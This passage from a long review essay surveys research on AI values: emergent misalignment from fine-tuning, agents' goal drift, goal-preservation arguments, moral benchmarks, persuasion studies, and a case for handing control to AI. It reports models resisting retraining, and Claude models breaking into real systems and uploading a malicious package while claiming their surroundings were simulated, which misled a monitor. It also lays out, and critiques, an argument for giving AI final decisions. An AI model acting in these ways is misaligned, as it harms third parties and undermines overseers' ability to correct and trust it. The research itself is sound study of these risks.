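- A model trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not volunteer malice elsewhere. The insecure-code model usually still refused such requests.
- A model trained on the same insecure code, but with users asking for the flaws, for example to teach a class, seemed unaffected.

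The last comparison is the most informative because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues infer that the result depends on the intent the replies seem to express, which is malicious when they hide a flaw from a trusting user but not when they supply one for a lesson.

#### How common the effect is

The rate depends heavily on the model and the training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice instead of code. The table combines their results with those of Betley and colleagues on the same eight questions.

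| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful advice | 23–27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful advice | 21–27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmful advice | 17–28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful advice | 25–35% |

Good advice from the same fields produced misaligned answers less than 0.5 percent of the time.

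These figures overstate how often the models would misbehave on an ordinary question. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team chose the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6 percent.

Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the questions with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. When trained on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence by having the speaker end the friendship, but when trained on insecure code, it had the speaker threaten the traitor with a gun. The researchers reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs. Those two models each have more than 200 billion weights, which suggests that the effect appears only above a certain size, although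 another model with 671 billion weights showed it in only one run.

That apparent threshold can't apply in every case, because Vetter and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Insecure code seems to be a weaker trigger than bad advice, and small models may need the stronger trigger.

#### Why it happens

One explanation is based on the personas that a network learns from text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) analyzed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features. Strengthening one feature, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad answers wrote about having a "bad boy" persona.

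Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, more than fine-tuning had, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Stories about villains and domination recurred across the web pages that activated the features most strongly. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did, so the form of the text matters as well as its subject.

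Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the distance between a network's internal representation of each of 822 prompts and the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Changing only the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent. When they simply told a model to act as an evil character, distance made no difference.

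*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a network's activity before fine-tuning predicts its alignment on particular questions afterwards. This is good evidence that the effect spreads by similarity and doesn't replace the whole assistant. But similarity explains where the bad answers appear better than it explains their content, and it doesn't settle why training on flawed code should lead to talk of enslaving people and not just to flawed recipes. Both explanations may be partly right if fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the cause as contested.

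#### What repairs leave behind

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found an almost immediate recovery too, but traced much of it to a difference in the length of the training replies. When the lengths were equalised, further training could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

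Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that a model can pass the usual tests after further training meant to correct its behavior, yet still misbehave on other prompts. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models answered ordinary questions well but gave bad answers when the prompt asked for a code-like format.

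Mixing good and bad examples from the start had the same result. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 percent with the code-like format. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest safe. None of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

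Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined the comparison in which users had asked for insecure code for an innocent reason. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples behaved well unless a prompt mentioned an educational purpose, in which case it too became misaligned. The innocent reason had therefore limited where the misalignment appeared but had not prevented it.

These systematic shifts count as instability, since the user's wellbeing matters as much on a fishing trip as on a road trip. They are a problem for anyone who infers good values from good answers to a standard set of questions. However, they are only weak evidence for alien values. Betley and colleagues describe the bad behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and it resembles the behaviour of human villains.

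Preventing misalignment may work better than repairing it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that in five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping before it appeared would have kept at least 90 percent of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had been less hopeful because the skill and the misalignment did not separate clearly enough in a Qwen model. Stopping early may also leave some misalignment in the model. Under hostile prompts, the copy of Qwen3-235B saved before misalignment appeared behaved much like the fully trained one. Starting with a less misaligned model does not seem to prevent the problem either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study that compared four selections of text for the first phase of training. Narrow fine-tuning produced emergent misalignment with all four, including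 the one whose models had been least misaligned beforehand.

### Losing an assigned goal during a task

A model's priorities can also shift without any change to its weights. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its instructions over time. They had four models manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to pursue a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news of rivals' success and emails from unhappy stakeholders who wanted profits, but no message told it to change its goal.

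The researchers measured the share of the agent's budget that went into suitable stocks, with and without pressure. The drift score was the share without pressure minus the share under pressure. An agent that put 80 percent into low-emission companies without pressure and 60 percent under pressure scored 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The highest possible score was 1.

All four models drifted. Their drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and the pressure was towards profit, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when the two were reversed. The difference could mean that the models already favoured low emissions, but they drifted in both directions, so a prior preference wasn't the only cause. Telling an agent emphatically that it had only one goal reduced the drift substantially. With that instruction, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more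 than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

In that setting, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily to fund lower emissions later. Agents were generally worse at switching back the longer they had spent making money. Arike and colleagues suspect that as the record of a model's actions grows, the model increasingly continues the pattern in that record. The result resembles collecting useless keys, but it arises within a single task.

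These scores are limited evidence about the models' values, because the goals were assigned in the instructions, and a human manager might reasonably listen to stakeholders who wanted something different. The models are also old, though *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same code, argues that pressure from the context can still undermine agents' goals.

### A steady wrong goal or a mess

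A powerful system that steadily pursued a wrong goal would be dangerous in a different way from one that made unpredictable mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure is more common. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

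Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. For each run, we write 1 for the option the model chose and 0 for the others. If the model chose A in four runs and B in six, its averages are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, while the correct values are 1 and 0. The squared bias is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The next table uses this squared-difference version of bias. The researchers tried several versions and got similar results.

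| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The two models in the middle are wrong equally often, but the one that keeps choosing B looks more like a system with a wrong goal.

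Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, but that does not fully explain the pattern. When the researchers divided the answers to each science question into shorter and longer ones, the two groups were about equally accurate, but variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer ones.

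Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

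Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This is compatible with the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models have more coherent preferences, because a model can rank outcomes consistently in one-letter answers and still act inconsistently during a long task.

Error-incoherence can be high even when a model's failures are all alike. The model in the last row of the table makes the same mistake whenever it fails, yet it scores 0.90 because it usually succeeds. An agent that followed orders nine times out of ten and stole money the tenth time would also look incoherent, even if every theft served the same purpose. To rule out a hidden goal, researchers would need to check whether the rare failures have something in common, such as an opportunity that the other runs lacked.

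Most of the tasks also had a correct answer that training had clearly aimed at. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve. A more capable CoinRun agent, for example, would run to the wrong end of the level more reliably.

### Whether capable agents would protect their goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable agents would not let their goals drift, and Bostrom later included protecting one's goals among the aims he expects nearly any intelligent agent to have. Such an agent judges a change to its goal by the goal it has now, like the paperclip maximiser that was asked to care about ecosystems instead. Its present goal would usually be less likely to be achieved after the change, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change.

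Imagine a fund manager like the one in the drift experiment, but whose final goal really is low emissions. It expects to put 90 percent of its money into clean companies if it keeps this goal, and 20 percent if its owners retrain it to seek profit. It would be content after the retraining, but that gives it no reason to accept the retraining, because its present goal is low emissions.

If the argument is right, today's instability may last only until systems are capable enough to notice that their goals could be changed and try to prevent it. There is already some evidence of this behaviour, since some models have acted to keep their values when told they would be retrained.

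However, the argument applies only to an agent that already has a lasting goal about the future, and it is no reason to think that training will produce one. An agent with only a rule against lying has no reason to lie today to make sure it still has the rule tomorrow. Hägele and colleagues add that only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising one fixed goal. But this argument relies on counting possibilities, as the one for alien goals does, and it has the same weakness because developers work hard to make agents that stick to a task.

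An agent also needs the means to protect its goals. Gradient descent changes a model's weights whether or not this serves the model's goals, and the model could affect the result only indirectly, for instance through the replies that its trainers reward. Training on a few thousand coding examples was enough to change how GPT-4o answered questions about its wishes and about humans.

On this argument, a system with excellent values would have the same reason to resist retraining as the paperclip maximiser. That resistance would reassure someone who was sure the values were excellent, but it would also stop anyone from correcting them if they weren't.

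### When a model says that nothing is real

Another difficulty with experiments on values is that a model may treat them as experiments. Breaking into a simulated computer harms nobody, so a model that firmly objects to harming people could do it without any change in its values. Anthropic examined this possibility in its September 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

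In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation, but later said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's statements.

Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the record after making it clearer that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model single outputs from the incident, without the preceding work. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing.

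An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it continued. Taken alone, the original run looks like a stable value responding to a corrected fact.

These runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The models kept to their assigned exercise and gave too little weight to the people it might hurt. Anthropic found no sign of any other goal, so the runs fit neither a hidden alien purpose nor a model that drifts from its task as it works.

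Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. The newer models acted this way only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time that was true, so we can't infer from this result whether they would refrain from such actions in the real world.

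Testing whether a model keeps its values therefore requires knowing what it believes the facts are, which its written reasoning may not reveal. When Anthropic ran one of its new monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 record, the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

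## What "morally superior" means, and how models do on moral tests

A model's values could stay the same in every situation and still be bad. People who expect AI to have better values than ours therefore have to show more than stability and say what "better" means. Much of their evidence is that models answer written moral questions well. But answering such questions well is only part of being good, since a person can do it and still treat others badly.

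### Four parts of being morally better

Suppose two patients need the same liver and a hospital has to choose between them. Someone who makes this decision well needs at least four things:

- **Knowing what matters.** The considerations include how urgent each case is, how long each patient would live with the transplant, how long each has waited, and perhaps whether drinking caused the disease.
- **Judging the case.** Someone has to weigh these considerations for these two patients and reach a reasonable decision.
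- **Caring about the right things.** The decision-maker should want the patients to do well, and not just want good survival figures for the hospital.
- **Acting well under pressure.** The decision should stand when the hospital's director phones on behalf of a wealthy donor's brother.

People can have some of these and lack the others. A lecturer in medical ethics might list every consideration but weigh them badly. An experienced nurse might choose well but be unable to explain why. An administrator who cares only about survival figures will pick the right patient when that patient is also the more likely to survive. A surgeon who knows the considerations, weighs them well and cares about them may still give in to the director.

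In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar similarly distinguishes recognising and understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them. He notes that either can exist without the other, and that people who want to behave better don't usually think a PhD in moral philosophy is the most direct route. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, reports that the principles older models endorsed barely predicted their judgments of concrete cases.

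Skill at mathematics or coding helps with only some of this. It would help someone estimate each patient's chances or notice that two of their principles conflict, but it wouldn't settle how much a year of waiting should count against a better chance of survival, or make them care about either patient. Developers can also train a model on mathematics and code by having a program check its answers, which they can't do for a question like who should get the liver. So a model's rapid progress in mathematics is little reason to expect equal progress in ethics.

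### How people rate models' moral answers

In a Turing test, a machine passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. A moral version uses moral questions, and in a comparative version judges say which answers are better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried both with GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They asked 68 undergraduates to explain why ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or weren't wrong. For each act, they paired the best student answer with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults compared the pairs on ten qualities, without knowing that a computer had written half the answers.

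Participants judged GPT-4's answers to be more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students', though not more compassionate. The effect size was large by convention (r = 0.64), but r mainly reflects how consistently people leaned towards GPT-4, and most leaned only slightly. The median overall score was 1.4 on a scale from −10 (always preferring the student) to 10 (always preferring GPT-4).

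Once the participants knew that one answer in each pair came from a computer, 80 percent identified the computer's answer more than half the time. They also thought it rather unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence.

In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with someone harder to beat than undergraduates, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. The Decoder reports that 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. GPT models also outperformed ordinary people in a companion study, but by small margins.

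Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, repeated the comparison with some better-qualified judges. They used the older GPT-4 and only dilemmas the newspaper published after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised Appiah's replies. They gave it a sample of his writing to make the styles similar. Readers who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time. The preference was clear among the public (59.6 percent), but not among business students (51.3 percent). Academics and clergy chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but too few took part to distinguish this from an even split. When other participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness, the two sources scored about the same.

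In a second experiment, with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants knew. Before seeing any advice, 72.6 percent preferred to ask a human expert. The human's reply was preferred by 53.2 percent of those who read both replies with the sources labelled, and by 46.3 percent of those who read them without labels.

Models also do well when asked to find a way out of a dilemma instead of choosing a side. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), human-written compromises won 29 percent of comparisons with compromises written by three models, and human attempts to reframe the dilemma won 24 percent.

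#### What the ratings measure

The robbery question shows that a high rating can mean little. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both condemned the robbery, so raters could only compare how well each answer explained that verdict. Participants preferred GPT-4 most strongly on intelligence. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) points to evidence that sophisticated language and structure may make a model seem more intelligent.

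Appiah's dilemmas are harder, so raters had more substance to compare. But ratings still measure what readers approve of, and readers with a mistaken view may give low ratings to advice that would correct it. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* cites research showing that people don't always recognise good advice. People may also like advice without following it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when their choices had real incentives.

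### Why a convincing argument is weak evidence of a correct one

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The AI systems still shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while professional fundraisers raised an extra 7 pence.

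The AI systems seem to have won by giving more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also seemed unable to spot the inaccurate claims, since the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied.

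An argument's persuasiveness is evidence for its conclusion only if true conclusions are easier to argue for than false ones. After talking to an AI, 48 percent of people who had opposed a proposal supported it. If the AI could persuade just as many people of the opposite view, its success in persuading them would not be evidence for either view.

A chatbot can argue either side of a moral question if instructed to. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* was instructed to make lenient people judge an immoral act more harshly and harsh people judge it more leniently.

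Hackenburg and colleagues studied models instructed to persuade people about policy and charity. A model asked for balanced moral advice may deserve more trust. The effects on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, typically after ten months. Still, people who rate moral advice do so shortly after reading it, when a fluent and well-informed answer influences them most.

### Performance and competence

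Ratings measure moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by Haas, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes this from moral competence, which is producing such answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Similarly, a student who has memorised last year's exam answers can perform well without understanding the subject, but only until the questions change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it.

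The roadmap describes three obstacles to testing for competence. One, which it calls the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning from its training text, which includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them. UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed the co-author Joshua May, explains that the remedy is to write new cases in which a model that guesses the expected answer will go wrong.

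Moore and Gottlieb give a pair of such cases in *Moral evaluations*, a Stanford lecture on the roadmap. An infertile man's father offers to help him and his wife have a child. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and agrees. Both stories resemble discussions of incest, so a model that relies on that resemblance may condemn both. A competent judge would notice that the second involves no deception or pressure.

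Another obstacle is that many details interact in moral questions. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want tests that vary such details to see whether a model's answer changes only with the relevant ones. They also want researchers to repeat each case in different wordings and formats. The last obstacle is that moral norms vary between cultures, so they suggest an international effort to develop local tests.

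May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but says future ones might. The lecture's slides include the question of whether humans could pass by the same standard. Many probably couldn't, since irrelevant wording sways people too. The tests are still fair, because anyone who claims AI is morally better than people can give both the same tests and compare the results.

#### Knowing what matters

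Recent tests most strongly support the claim that models know moral considerations. For the MoReBench benchmark, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should include. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* reports that models averaged 77.5 percent on avoiding harmful advice but only 41.5 percent on weighing competing considerations.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers had written lists while the models had written open-ended answers. They gave models the same list-writing task for 100 of the dilemmas, and an automated judge checked how much of each philosopher's list the model's list covered. The table shows the three leading models and two of the four small ones.

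| Model | Score of the model's open-ended answer | Coverage by its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' points broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. After two models rewrote those points, the average score for open-ended answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality much better than earlier results suggested.

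There is good evidence that models know what matters morally. But a model with only 3 billion weights covered almost as much in its list as the leading models did, although its open-ended answers were much worse. Writing a thorough list therefore seems to require little of the skill that goes into a good answer. Many of the points that only models listed were about how to reason, such as connecting the reasons to the conclusion. Philosophers more often raised particular consequences, such as damage to a career or an institution.

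A ready-made moral dilemma leaves out most irrelevant detail. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models did better than lay people on such dilemmas, but several did worse than people when they had to pick out the relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write excellent lists and still fail at this.

#### Judging consistently on the job

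Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine leading models without assuming any right answer to the dilemmas. In one simulated job, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions forbid it to intervene without a manager's approval, but an engineer asks it to act at once. Libert and colleagues consider either choice defensible, and they check four things:

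- Rewording the situation shouldn't change the decision.
- As the leak gets worse, the model may switch from waiting to acting, but it shouldn't go back and forth.
- Its choices in identical runs shouldn't resemble coin tosses.
- If everyone affected prefers one option and the people in charge permit it, the model should choose it.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores (the fourth root of their product), so one weak result lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.52.

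No model met the conditions in all three jobs. In the worst case, rewording alone changed the rate at which a model took an action by 99 percentage points. Each rate came from 100 runs, and chance typically moves such a rate by 5 points or less. A model's success in one job didn't predict its success in another.

Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents. Three simulated jobs are too few to support such a general conclusion, and 99 points is the largest shift, not a typical one. But the result seriously weakens the case for calling these models morally better than people because of their written answers. The conditions are also only a minimum, since a model that never intervened, however bad the leak became, would satisfy the first three.

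### Better by whose standard

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning it gave more weight to the greatest total good. A utilitarian would call this progress, but someone who believes people have rights that no amount of total good can override would say the model had got worse.

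Asking experts doesn't settle what "morally superior" means, because ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

What "better" could mean depends on what morality is, and philosophers give three main kinds of answer.

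For a **moral realist**, an AI's values are better than ours if they are closer to the moral truth. An AI could then be right when every human is wrong, as a lone abolitionist might have been in a society that accepted slavery. In that case, the AI would look defective to us.

On an **ideal-reflection** view, better values are those we would hold if we knew more and reasoned more carefully. An AI could investigate what those values are without assuming that moral facts exist independently of us. For example, it could ask whether people who understood how farm animals live would still accept factory farming. But different people might reflect equally well and still disagree.

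A **relativist** thinks that values are better or worse only by the standards of some person or culture. An AI could still be morally better than us by our own standards, for instance by never showing the favouritism that we condemn but practise. But wherever its standards differed from ours, its values would be worse by our standards, and there would be no higher standard to appeal to.

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, the philosopher Jacob Sparks warns against defining "good" as whatever satisfies human preferences. Majorities have preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their race or sex. Sparks argues that making a moral judgment requires being able to ask whether any given goal, including satisfying people, is right to pursue. A machine that predicted our preferences perfectly might never ask that question. Sparks sees no reason to think a machine that could ask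 it is impossible, but finds no clear way to build one.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose judging whether a model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent, because moral disagreement rules out a definitive answer key. Such a test can expose bad reasoning whichever account of morality is true, but it can't show that a reasonable AI has better values than a reasonable person who disagrees with it.

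#### Whether evolution undermines our own values

The case for superior AI values often starts from the evolutionary origin of human ones. Dale and Saad (2024) examine the implications of this origin in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it.

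According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them, favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally right. The philosopher Sharon Street uses such an argument against moral realism, the view that moral facts don't depend on our attitudes. She believes they do depend on our attitudes, which would make it less mysterious that we know something about them, just as we can know the rules of etiquette.

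The most ambitious version holds that our values are deeply mistaken and that we have no way to correct them. If so, nobody could say which values to give an AI. Telling it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, wouldn't help, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgment. Dale and Saad consider arguments against all our values the least plausible, but think narrower arguments could still change which values an AI should have.

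If the ambitious argument succeeds, it also undermines the values of AI. Models learn about morality from human writing and human raters, and developers who try to give a model a moral character rely on their own evolved sense of morality.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer a narrower argument that is more useful to someone who expects AI to be morally better than us. They argue that evolutionary explanations cast doubt on our selfish values but not on our concern for everyone's good. If they are right, an AI that learned this concern without the selfishness would be an improvement. But we can reach that conclusion only if we trust some human values enough to use them to correct others. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views share influence over what the AI does.

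### Whether AI could answer questions that nobody can check

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60 percent chance that people could, in principle, build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if that's impossible, Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to come closer to the right answers than humans do.

Part of the case is an analogy with humans. People know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with every appearance of age. Evolution selected us for reproduction, not philosophy, yet we can do some philosophy. Developers will aim more directly at clear thinking, so their systems should be better at philosophy than we are. Philosophy also needs no laboratory, so progress could be quick, and superintelligent systems might invent new methods.

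The analogy is weakest for ethics, because it assumes that humans have the moral knowledge that debunking arguments challenge. Bentham's Bulldog also considers the worry that a system that has never felt pain might not see why pain is bad. One reply is that models pick up human intuitions from human text, but they will pick up human mistakes too. The other is to build conscious AI for the purpose.

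Bentham's Bulldog offers two detailed plans. In the "escalating ladder", philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to improve the systems. The improved systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, a student can see that Derek Parfit is a fine philosopher without being able to write like him.

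Hackenburg and colleagues' results are a reason for doubt, since their listeners found false claims about as persuasive as true ones. Professional philosophers would be harder to fool, but training that rewards whatever impresses them will also reward misleading arguments that do. Errors could also build up. If each of ten generations had an independent 90 percent chance of rewarding better philosophy over merely more convincing philosophy, the chance that all ten did so would be about 35 percent.

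Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ladder might produce a perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian who never agree, and suggests trusting the systems where they do agree. Agreement is good evidence only if the systems reached their views independently. Models may instead agree because their training text overlaps, as Mazeika and colleagues suggested.

The researcher Carl Shulman proposed the other plan. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test which systems did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and then ask those systems the moral questions. This avoids relying on what graders find impressive.

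Two systems could forecast equally well and still disagree about how much a chicken's suffering matters, so their forecasting records wouldn't reveal this difference in values. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning might not be enough without the right starting intuitions, but replies that a superintelligence would at least be free of some familiar human biases. For example, people often fail to feel that a disaster that kills 20,000 people is much worse than one that kills 2,000.

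An AI without that bias would judge some cases better than most of us, by standards most of us already accept. This makes the more modest prediction that AI could come closer to the right answers than humans do easier to defend than the 60 percent estimate. Correcting a known bias doesn't require settling whether the Kantian or the utilitarian is right.

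## Whether better values would justify handing over control

If an AI judged moral questions better than most people, it could still just give advice and leave the decisions to us. Supporters of handover think such an AI should eventually have the final say over society's most important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog argued for this in June 2026, mainly claiming that AI would decide better than we do.

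### The argument from better decisions

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. AI could be more virtuous than people, because developers can build it with moral aims in mind.
2. AI could be far more intelligent, and many future decisions will depend on hard questions of fact.
3. AI could decide faster, and rapid technological change will leave little time for deciding.
4. An AI that reflected on morality would avoid grave errors that people, or an AI built to keep our present values, would go on making.
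5. Whoever would make the best decisions should make them.

Bentham's Bulldog argues for the first four and calls the fifth plausible. The first is largely a forecast, because current models' priorities change with the task. Bentham's Bulldog would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, but only if Claude were coherent enough for the job.

The second and third premises support less than a full handover of control. An AI that understood how to prevent a war over resources in space could explain its plan to a government. Speed is a better reason for letting a machine act alone, but people can authorise a narrow response in advance. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall too far.

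The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Nearly every past society practised some cruelty that its members thought normal, so there is reason to doubt that ours is an exception. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that we may be wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, and that we may come to neglect digital minds (AI systems that have experiences).

Advice might not correct such errors. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. People also correct the errors they least mind giving up, so the ones left for an AI to point out will tend to be those we most want to keep. This is a good reason to doubt that wise advisers would be enough, though it doesn't show that an AI would identify the errors correctly.

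Bentham's Bulldog also roughly estimates that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral views might have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. An unguided future, which Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in control, might have less than a tenth of that. If the best future is worth 100, the unguided one would then be worth less than 1. A handover with a 2 percent chance of producing the best future would have a higher expected value, even if it otherwise produced nothing of value.

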